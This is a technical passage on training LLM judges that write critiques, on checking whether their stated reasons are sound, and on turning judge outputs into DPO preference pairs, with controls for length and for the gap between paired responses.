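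Reward models that output only a score can also be very accurate. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, a score-only model with 27 billion parameters, at 93.8% on RewardBench. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter judge, which writes out its criteria first, scores 87.2%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content despite differences in style, the paper's judge scores 75.7% and Skywork's model 67.3%. The two models differ in base model and training data, so neither result isolates the effect of writing out an evaluation.

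Label-only judges are also much faster, since they don't write a critique first. Wang and colleagues consider the extra time negligible when a judge scores data to train another model, but significant when it ranks responses while a user waits. For plain comparisons, then, asking a good judge for critiques adds little accuracy. The critiques may still be useful for checking the judge's work or rewriting responses, if they are true.

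### Are the critiques true?

Wang and colleagues tested this with MetaCritique, a method for checking critiques. The judge receives a question and one answer, writes a critique and decides whether the answer is correct. GPT-4 then splits the critique into simple statements, such as "the answer is irrelevant to the question", and decides whether each is true. Precision is the share of statements GPT-4 marks as true.

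To measure completeness, GPT-4 also writes its own critique of the answer and splits that critique into statements. Recall is the share of these statements that the judge's critique covers.

| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-70B | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Auto-J | 76.4% | 70.7% |
| Self-taught evaluator (70B) | 77.6% | 59.6% |
| People | 83.2% | 60.7% |

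The self-taught evaluator, which was trained on constructed pairs of responses, is slightly more accurate than SFR-Judge-8B on Wang and colleagues' comparison benchmarks, but its critiques on MetaCritique contain more false statements. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the evaluator was trained only on comparisons, while MetaCritique involves a single answer.

Even at 93.1% precision, many critiques contain a mistake. If each statement were independently true with that probability, about half of ten-statement critiques would contain at least one false statement ($1 - 0.931^{10} = 0.51$).

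The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 decides what counts as true, and recall measures agreement with GPT-4 about what is worth mentioning. A person who names only the decisive fault gets low recall. Auto-J learned from GPT-4's evaluations, which probably explains why its recall is as high as that of the much larger SFR-Judge-70B. Precision also gives full credit for true but trivial remarks, so a critique that only praises response B's friendly tone could score 100%.

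### Right labels with wrong reasons

In the earlier example of filtering by label, 18% of the evaluations that passed were lucky guesses. More generally, if the teacher knows the answer in a share $k$ of cases and otherwise guesses among $m$ possible answers, the share of lucky guesses among the evaluations that pass is

$$\frac{(1-k)/m}{k + (1-k)/m}$$

The earlier example had $k = 0.7$ and $m = 2$. With the same $k$ and a mathematics problem with a thousand plausible answers, the share falls to about 0.04%. Checking the final answer therefore filters out bad reasoning far better in mathematics than in comparisons. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because a lucky guess earns the full reward and training makes the accompanying critique more likely.

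In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning in models' solutions to mathematics problems, and compared the models' critiques of paired responses with critiques by people. Correct mathematics answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare, but correct labels with flawed critiques were common. When the label was wrong, the critique was almost always wrong too.

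A judge can also pick the right response for a bad reason, rather than by guessing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says a presentation went terribly. Response A offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, while response B explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly picks A, but its stated reason is that the bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained with this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

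To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference critique for each pair, either by explaining a known label or by merging several people's reviews. Gemini then identified the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the judge's critique named them. The team calls a correct label with a critique that fails this check "spurious correctness", and reports it as a share of all correct labels. On HelpSteer3, this share was 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning.

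These shares can include valid reasons that the reference doesn't mention, as well as bad reasoning. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it rarely matters, since the strongest models have low rates. But the strong models may agree because they share a view of what matters, rather than because they are right.

A judge's reasons may matter a good deal when a policy is trained against it. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B label HelpSteer3 pairs with nearly equal accuracy, 74.1% and 74.7%, but Qwen3-14B has a lower rate of spurious correctness (40.0%). When Lai and colleagues used each as the judge in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

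Across all the judges tested this way, the average quality of the resulting policies had a correlation of 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs that had both a right label and a matching critique, and 0.366 with label accuracy alone. But this covers only about seven judges, one of which produced the collapse. Label accuracy also varied too little to predict much, since every judge scored between about 73% and 76%.

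### Rewarding only the label can make the reasons worse

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with two different rewards. One paid for every right label, and the other only for a right label with a critique that matched the reference. Gpt-oss-120b did the checking during training because Gemini would have been too expensive. These are the results on HelpSteer3:

| Training | Right label | Wrong reason, among right labels | Right label and reason |
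|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Label reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Label and reason reward | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

With the label reward, the judge became slightly more accurate, but its critiques got worse. For Qwen3-8B on the same test, however, the share of wrong reasons fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in a judge that writes several criteria, decides which response is better on each or declares a tie, and then gives an overall label. Another model turned people's written feedback on HelpSteer3 responses into reference evaluations. Training with the label reward raised overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge seemed to pick an overall winner first and then favour it on the individual criteria.

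To counter this, Chen and colleagues trained a second model, called a probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion. The probe never sees the judge's other decisions or overall label. Suppose the judge prefers response A on all five of its criteria, but the probe agrees on only three. The judge then earns 3/5 of the reward for criteria, even if A is the right overall choice. The judge also learns from reference criteria by the same kind of self-distillation that Hong and colleagues used with human explanations.

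With both additions, accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%, compared with 56.5% and 75.6% without the probe's reward. A 4-billion-parameter probe trained for this narrow task worked better than a 32-billion-parameter model not trained for it.

### Learning from a small number of human critiques

The reference critiques in *R-Align* came mostly from Gemini. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. They trained a helper model on those 12,000 to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If there are $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

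$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. Leaving out the incorrect point would raise the score to 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does.

This score counts as a bonus for the judge only when its label is correct. If all its evaluations of a pair are wrong, the judge receives the list of points and their marks, but not the correct label, and revises one evaluation. If the revised evaluation is correct, it replaces the original, so reinforcement learning has a correct evaluation to compare with the wrong ones.

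A judge based on Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with rewards only for format and label. Removing the bonus while keeping the revisions lowered the average to about 68.2% and raised the share of correct labels that came with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 counted a critique as unreliable if it agreed with no more than half of the human critique's core argument.

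Training the judge to copy the human critiques was less effective. SFT on them raised Gemma's average from 63.1% to 65.2% but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 62.9% to 61.4%, while the full method raised Qwen3-4B's to 69.2%.

Any method that compares critiques needs a rule for what counts as a reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a model to reduce each evaluation to a list of specific problems. The model discards vague remarks such as "needs improvement", merges duplicates and adds no judgements of its own. If nothing specific remains, the list stays empty, so a judge gets no credit for remarks that would fit almost any response.

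### Checking reasons without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that a critique needn't match anyone else's as long as it supports its own verdict. Their method, DeCert, scores each critique in three ways:

- Soundness measures whether the responses support the critique's claims and whether its conclusions follow from those claims.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues it addresses. A model lists these issues beforehand without seeing the critique.
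- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the label.

DeCert calculates decision support by giving each criterion a weight and assuming that every criterion the critique leaves out favours the other response. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a critique establishes that A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others. The worst case for A is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20. This is positive, so A wins regardless of the other criteria. A critique that establishes only that A is clearer has a worst case of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so it doesn't justify choosing A, even if A is better. DeCert converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.60 and 0.15.

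The overall score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63.

Sun and colleagues sampled eight evaluations of each pair of responses, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some labels were right and others wrong, they paired the best evaluation with the worst for DPO. When all eight labels were right, which would normally rule out making a DPO pair, they paired the best critique with the worst if the difference was large enough. These critique-based pairs made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs. Adding them to training based only on labels raised the share of RM-Bench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, though some of the gain may come from having more pairs.

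The table compares label accuracy in the four studies when the training signal came from labels alone and when it also covered the reasons.

| Study | Judge and test | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, RewardBench | 83.5% | 85.3% |
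| Li, Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, seven benchmarks | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |

The gains are fairly consistent but small, and they can disappear. Lai and colleagues' smaller judge gained less than a point on each of two tests and lost 0.1 points on a third. In every study, the judge trained on reasons also received extra information, such as Gemini's explanations or people's critiques. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the criteria that a stronger model or a person uses.

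Sun and colleagues also tested whether critiques change when the text they describe changes. In each of 1,000 pairs, they made a small edit to one response that changed an important fact. The trained Llama judge updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. Conclusions that didn't follow from the stated reasons fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

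A critique that responds to the evidence could still justify a choice the judge had effectively made before writing it. Sun and colleagues say that their tests don't establish whether critiques reflect how the model reaches its decision. Researchers could investigate this by altering the critique partway through and seeing whether the label changes.

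## How are the judge's outputs turned into preference pairs?

The developer starts with queries, often from the SFT data. The policy, or a group of other models, writes several responses to each query, and the judge evaluates them. A program then picks a better and a worse response and stores them with the query as a preference pair for DPO. It skips the query if the evaluations don't clearly separate any two responses.

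### One query with four responses

The recipe for LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models, is detailed enough to follow by hand. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, had the policy write four responses to each query at a temperature of 1.0. They prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to score each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the better output and the lowest-scoring one the worse. When several responses tied for the highest score, a program picked one at random. When several tied for the lowest, it could use two of them, each in its own pair. A pair then had to meet three conditions:

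- The better response scored at least 7.
- The scores differed by at least 2.
- The longer response had at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

Suppose the policy writes these responses to the question about sliced apples:

| Response | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the slices in water with lemon juice | 60 | 9 |
| Wrap them tightly and put them in the fridge | 50 | 7 |
| Leave them by an open window | 45 | 2 |
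| Dry them in the sun, with several tips on how | 110 | 2 |

The lemon juice response is the better output, and two responses tie for the lowest score, so there are two possible pairs. The pair with the open window response passes the length check, because 60 tokens is 1.33 times 45. The pair with the sun response fails, because 110 tokens is 1.83 times 60. The query therefore yields one pair, and the fridge response goes unused. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 would yield no pairs because the gap is too small, and neither would scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2, because even the best response scores too low.

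These rules left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Fewer pairs remain when a policy's answers are similar in quality. On one collection of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter policy yielded 5,000 pairs with brief reasoning and 874 with long reasoning. Longer reasoning probably made the four answers more alike in quality, but the team also dropped pairs with very long responses, which may have contributed to the lower count.

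### Highest against lowest, or a knockout

Wang and colleagues used the same highest-against-lowest rule with SFR-Judge, which rated each response on a five-point scale. The expected score described earlier can break many of the ties on such a coarse scale. Sampling more responses also helps, but it takes more compute. The baseline in *BEACON* (2025) samples 16 responses to every query and drops queries whose responses all have the same score. The proposed method starts with three responses and samples more adaptively, up to 16.

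If a judge only compares responses, a knockout tournament can select the ones to use in preference pairs. Yu and colleagues had a policy write 16 responses to each query, ran a tournament with RISE-Judge, and kept the two best and two worst responses for DPO.

One way to run such a tournament on 16 responses takes 20 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Eight first-round matches split the responses into eight winners and eight losers. Two more rounds among the winners (four matches, then two) leave the two best. The losers also go through two more rounds, but the loser of each match advances, which leaves the two worst.

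A knockout is a poor way to find the single best response, but it suits preference pairs, which need only a clear difference in quality. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best of the 16 responses wins all three rounds with a probability of only 0.8³, or 51%. However, the two responses picked as best have each won three matches and the two picked as worst have each lost three, so the judge would usually have to make several mistakes to produce a pair that ranks the worse response above the better one.

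### Rewriting a response from its critique

A third method uses the judge's critiques to improve responses. After SFR-Judge-70B scored the responses, Wang and colleagues gave it each low-scoring response with the query and the critique, and asked for an improved version. They told it not to begin with a phrase such as "Here is an improved response", which would have identified the text as a rewrite. In each preference pair, the rewrite was the better response and the original was the worse one.

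A good rewrite of the twelve-minute egg response might keep its friendly paragraphs and change the time to six minutes, so the two responses would differ mainly in the mistake. Two separately sampled responses usually differ in many other ways. Rewriting also works when all the sampled responses are equally bad. In Wang and colleagues' test, rewriting produced a slightly better policy than pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one. The policies' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were 44.3% and 42.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions.

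However, this method assumes the rewrite is better. If the judge wrongly marks six minutes as an error, the rewrite may introduce a real one, and DPO will then train the policy to prefer the incorrect response. A simple safeguard is to have the judge compare the rewrite with the original and keep the pair only if the rewrite wins. The two responses also come from different models, here a 70-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter policy, so the policy may learn to imitate the judge's style instead of fixing the mistake.

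*Jais 2* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model family, also uses critiques. A leading general model takes a query and a response, criticises the response and supplies a preferred one. The dataset has over 200,000 pairs.

### What agreement between the two orders removes

New responses from a policy have no reference labels, so developers often keep only the pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. Suppose the judge is right with probability $p$ in each order and its errors in the two orders are independent. Then

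$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$, the judge's two verdicts agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs and are right on 0.64/0.68 = 94% of those. Out of 1,000 pairs, the developer keeps 680, of which 40 have the wrong label. Without the check, 200 of the 1,000 pairs would have the wrong label.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The table shows four judges that are all right 80% of the time, averaged over the two orders.

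| How the judge makes its errors | Pairs kept | Kept pairs with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| It picks the first response on 40% of pairs and is right on the rest | 60% | 100% |
| Errors in the two orders are independent | 68% | 94% |
| It is wrong in both orders on 10% of pairs, with independent errors on the rest | 82% | 86% |
| It makes the same errors in both orders | 100% | 80% |

The check removes position bias but not errors that don't depend on the order. A judge that likes long answers, for example, will pick the long answer both times. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, and in this table the judge with the highest rate produces the worst data.

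### A small study where the shared error was length

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted to make a small Chinese model sound less formulaic. The policy, based on Qwen3-0.6B, wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, and Qian formed 382 pairs of essays that differed in length by at most 100 characters. The judge was a prompted GLM-5.3-Flash, which had picked the right answer on all 16 test pairs. It compared each pair of essays in both orders, and Qian kept the 307 pairs (80%) for which it picked the same essay both times. Qian trained on up to 240 of these and held out the other 67.

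If the judge's errors in the two orders had been independent, 80% agreement would mean that it was right 89% of the time in each order and about 98% of the time on the pairs that were kept. But it had picked the shorter essay in 68% of those pairs. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the policy's essays were already shorter than that, so this preference pushed the policy further from the requested length.

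| Training | Median length (characters) | Win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | – |
| DPO on 89 pairs | 151 | 83% |
| DPO on 240 pairs | 75 | Not tested |
| DPO on 90 pairs within 30 characters of each other | 121 | Not tested |
| DPO on 240 pairs, with an SFT term of weight 0.3 | 173 | Not tested |
| DPO on 240 pairs, with an SFT term of weight 0.1 | 156 | 77% |

With 240 pairs, the essays shrank to a quarter of the requested length. This run also trained for more steps than the one with 89 pairs (480 against 300), so the extra pairs may not be the only cause. Neither balancing lengths across the dataset nor restricting it to pairs of nearly equal length prevented the problem. Qian's explanation is that a colloquial style tends to be brief, so a policy that learns the style also learns to write less.

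To counter the shortening, Qian added the SFT loss on the better essay, much as Wang and colleagues did when they trained SFR-Judge. This loss keeps the model likely to write essays like the better one, which are of ordinary length. Giving it a weight of 0.3 restored more of the length but lost the colloquial style, so Qian chose 0.1. At that weight, the essays were still much shorter than they had been originally.

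The win rates come from only 24 comparisons, judged by the same model that labelled the training data. The win rates show that the policy learned that model's preferences, but not that Chinese readers would prefer the result.

### Controlling length

Judges more often err in the other direction, preferring long responses. In one fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the better response was at least 538 tokens longer than the worse one. This preference seems to affect the policy too. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the policy's responses were about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o labelled the training pairs than when a simple rule preferred whichever response came from the larger model.

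Olmo 3 limits the difference in length between paired chat responses to 100 tokens, while LLM-jp-4 limits the ratio of their lengths to 1.5. The fixed limit is looser for short responses and stricter for long ones. For example, it allows a 50-token response to be paired with a 150-token one, but not a 1,000-token response with a 1,500-token one, while the ratio limit allows only the second pair. Under either limit, the preferred response can still be consistently the longer or the shorter one, as Qian's essays show.

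Length control lowered Olmo 3's scores on mathematics tests, where writing more helps, but the developers nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. The more concise policy also performed better after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The developers attribute this to that stage's cap on response length, under which a concise policy could fit more reasoning.

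Developers can also change the loss. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, divide each response's log-ratio $h(y)$ by its number of tokens, so that a long response doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens.

### Whose responses should the pairs contain?

When the policy writes both responses in a pair, the pair has the same advantages as evaluations a judge writes itself. The mistakes are the policy's own, and the label can't be guessed from a difference in authorship. But the better response can't exceed what the policy can write. Other models can supply better responses, but in their own styles.

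Curci and colleagues worked out how much a style can reveal. Suppose a large model always writes the better response and a small model the worse one. Let $p_L$ and $p_S$ be the shares of their responses that contain some surface feature, such as bold headings. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which response has the "better" label with accuracy

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_L - p_S|$$

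If the large model's response is always the preferred one, and the large model uses bold headings in 90% of its responses and the small one in 30%, then picking the response with bold headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred response 80% of the time. The policy can then reduce its DPO loss a good deal by learning to write bold headings. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When many models write the responses and a judge picks the winners, a model that often uses bold headings sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so bold headings are a much weaker predictor of which response is preferred.

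To test this, Curci and colleagues took a dataset of responses written by many models and judged by a model. They replaced the responses with new ones from two models of the same family and always marked the larger model's response as better. In the Qwen3 pairs, the better response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. Responses from one pair of OLMo 2 models differed little in length, but on mathematics questions a classifier given only formatting still ranked a better response above a worse one 83% of the time, and it did so every time with another pair of models.

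The original judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets, built without a judge, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than the two-model data for three of the four policies tested, but the gains were well below those from the judged data.

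*Olmo 3* reports a better result for pairs from two models. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter policy's average over nine benchmarks.

| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (the policy after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2, with many writers and GPT-4o as judge | 55.5 |
| New writers, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the writers | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring response as the worse output | 57.4 |
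| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Here the two-model pairs did as well as the best judged data. The two studies used different policies, queries and amounts of training. Curci and colleagues always trained on 128,000 pairs, whereas the Olmo 3 developers tuned the number after finding that scores on two benchmarks stopped rising at 75,000 to 100,000 two-model pairs. In both studies, judged pairs added something that the size of the writing model doesn't provide.

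Neither study compares a policy's own responses with those of other models while keeping everything else fixed. For safety data, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tried two sources for the better response, a refusal written by a person and a refusal by the policy itself, which a system message had told to refuse. It chose the policy's own refusals.

### How far apart should the two responses be?

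A wide quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses makes a wrong label less likely and gives the policy a clearer training signal. In the Olmo 3 table, using a newer judge and newer models to generate the responses brought no improvement at first. The developers suspected that nearly all the new responses were good, leaving too little contrast to learn from. Adding responses from weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average score by two points.

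The score gap between the chosen and rejected responses can also be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses to each query from four policies and scored them with a reward model. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, drawing more samples didn't steadily improve the trained policy and often made it worse. They then calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each query and picked responses at seven points: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Training on each possible pair of points gave 21 versions of each policy.

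The best pairs usually combine a response scoring near $\mu + 2\sigma$ with one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairs of good responses did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% for $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$. Pairing the highest with the lowest also produced the lowest training loss, so the policy had probably learned to recognise unusually bad responses rather than what makes a response good.

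This warning matters mainly to developers who sample very many responses. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of four is on average 1.0 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 16 is 1.8 below, and the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below. With 4 or 16 responses, the lowest is rarely too extreme. For larger samples, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all the responses as the better output and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the worse. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extremes.

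The quality of the better response may matter in its own right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot directly make excellent responses more likely if the data contain none, however clear the preferences are. LLM-jp-4's minimum score of 7 is consistent with this. But an experiment in *Olmo 3* shows that a model can learn from the contrast between two responses even when training on the better one alone no longer helps. SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered a reasoning model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same kind of responses, paired with worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 72.9.

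### Using the strength of a preference

Most of these recipes turn scores into a simple "better" and "worse". In LLM-jp-4's data, a pair with scores of 10 and 2 counts the same in training as a pair with scores of 8 and 6. A developer can instead build the judge's confidence into the loss. Write $\Delta = \beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)$ for the quantity inside the DPO loss, and let $q$ be the probability that the label is right. The loss becomes

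$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Ordinary DPO sets $q = 1$, and its loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. When $q$ is between 0.5 and 1, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$. This minimum is at 2.94 for $q = 0.95$ but at 0.41 for $q = 0.6$, so training stops increasing $\Delta$ sooner on pairs where the preference is less certain.

The value of $q$ could come from the judge's own probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two answers. If the judge is overconfident, the method restrains training too little. When the judge is confidently wrong, as it might be about a long answer full of errors, $q$ is high and the wrong label gets almost full weight.

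Another option is to subtract a margin $m$ that grows with the gap between the scores, which makes the loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$. With $m = 1$, a pair starts with a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, so the policy has to separate the two responses further to reach the same loss. Xiao and colleagues' poor results with narrow gaps suggest that such pairs should get less weight. Discarding them, as LLM-jp-4's rules do, is a cruder way to do much the same thing.

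### Who labels the data in open recipes?

Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, had GPT-4o judge responses from a pool of models, in a procedure modelled on UltraFeedback. OLMo 2 did much the same. Later recipes vary more:

| Recipe | Who wrote the responses | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Other models | GPT-4.1 for some pairs, the writer's size for others |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | The policy | A reward model trained in-house, for writing tasks |
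| *Jais 2* | A model, with a general model's preferred version | The general model's critique and rewrite |
| Liu, Kawahara and colleagues | The policy | gpt-oss-120b |

Most of these recipes use prompted general models as judges, and only the Index SLM developers report using a judge they trained themselves. Judges trained to write critiques, such as SFR-Judge and RISE-Judge, have labelled preference data mainly in their developers' own experiments, although Yu and colleagues also used theirs on an internal policy model at China Telecom. The sample of recipes is small, but it fits Lambert's advice that training a judge is generally unnecessary for ordinary data.

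Licences also affect the choice. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models for building training data because the models' terms restrict what developers may do with the outputs or with models trained on them. They rejected datasets built partly with those models for the same reason. By that reasoning, they would probably have to reject RISE-Judge, which learned from GPT-4o, and SFR-Judge, which learned from Llama.

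## Do models trained on the judge's preference data improve?

Policies usually improve when they train on a judge's preference data. In the SFR-Judge and RISE-Judge experiments, the trained judges' data also produced slightly better policies than other labellers' data did. However, a judge's accuracy on benchmarks only roughly predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

### How accurate are trained judges?

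SFR-Judge-70B averages 84.3% on Wang and colleagues' seven comparison benchmarks, and a prompted GPT-4o averages 76.8%. More than half of that lead comes from two benchmarks, one of which is PreferenceBench, where SFR-Judge scores 96.3% and GPT-4o 78.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 scores 95.2% on PreferenceBench but averages only 69.0% across all seven, so PreferenceBench probably favours judges trained on similar data.

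The other is Auto-J's test set, which allows ties. SFR-Judge scores 63.5% on it and GPT-4o 51.3%. About 27% of the pairs are ties, so a judge that never declared a tie could score at most 73%. SFR-Judge leads GPT-4o by an average of 4.5 points on the remaining five benchmarks, though GPT-4o is slightly ahead on one of them, a test of long answers.

Those models date from 2024. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares newer evaluators on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table combines some of its figures with those Hong and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4 and for their own judge, which learned from human explanations.

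| Evaluator | How it works | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Prompted, with rubrics and tools | 85.0% | 91.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Trained, score only | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Hong and colleagues' judge (30B) | Trained, with critique | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Trained, with critique | 71.0% | 83.9% |
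| GPT-4o | Prompted | 64.9% | 73.1% |

Both studies tested RM-R1, and their scores for it differ by less than two points, so the rows are roughly comparable. The best trained judge in the table outputs only a score. The two trained judges that write critiques score lower on RewardBench 2 than a prompted Qwen3.5-27B, although they started from older models. Neither study includes SFR-Judge or RISE-Judge, but beating GPT-4o no longer shows that a trained judge is better than a good general model.

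Skill-RM improves a judge without training it. The judge receives instructions for finding the rubrics, checklists and tools that suit each query, and consults only those. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average over three benchmarks from 83.9% to 86.2%. Putting the resources directly into the prompt instead lowered the average to 81.0%.

Accuracy varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. One part of RewardBench 2 tests precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Malik and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 66.3% on this part and 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers. Hong and colleagues' judge scores 48.8% and 85.7%. A developer who needs preference pairs about such instructions would do better to check them with a short program.

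### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of responses that depend on supplied text, such as summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. After its extra training on checking answers against sources, SFR-Judge-8B scored 55.6%, about the same as OpenAI's o1 (55.3%). Wang and colleagues gave the same training to the plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, which scored only 45.2%, so the earlier, general judge training added about 10 points.

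Even so, 55.6% is far below the 80.9% that SFR-Judge-8B averages on the seven general benchmarks. The real difference may be smaller. A score below 50% from a trained judge choosing between two responses is worse than random guessing, which suggests stricter scoring, perhaps requiring the judge to choose correctly with the responses shown in both orders.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues provide a starker example with IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge ranks responses by their compliance with instructions. Rankings are scored by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and about 0 for a random one. Skywork-Reward-V2, close to the top of the table above, averages only 0.13, and RRM-32B 0.07. A prompted Qwen3.5-27B averages 0.41, and Skill-RM 0.52. Skywork-Reward-V2 and Skill-RM have nearly the same RewardBench 2 score, so a developer choosing a judge by that score could easily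 pick Skywork's model, which is almost useless for this task.

### Consistency on close pairs

Most benchmarks pair responses from different models, but preference data often pair responses from a single policy, which are harder to tell apart. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects judges. They collected 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of the hard set. Judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the verdict changed.

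Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 general models and changed its verdict on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 14.3% and 43.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22.1% and 57.3%. These figures include random variation as well as position bias, because the models ran at their default temperatures.

Feng and colleagues also calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.08. The model gave conflicting verdicts on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Circular preferences among three or more answers therefore add very little, and a developer can find most of the inconsistency by asking the judge about each pair twice.

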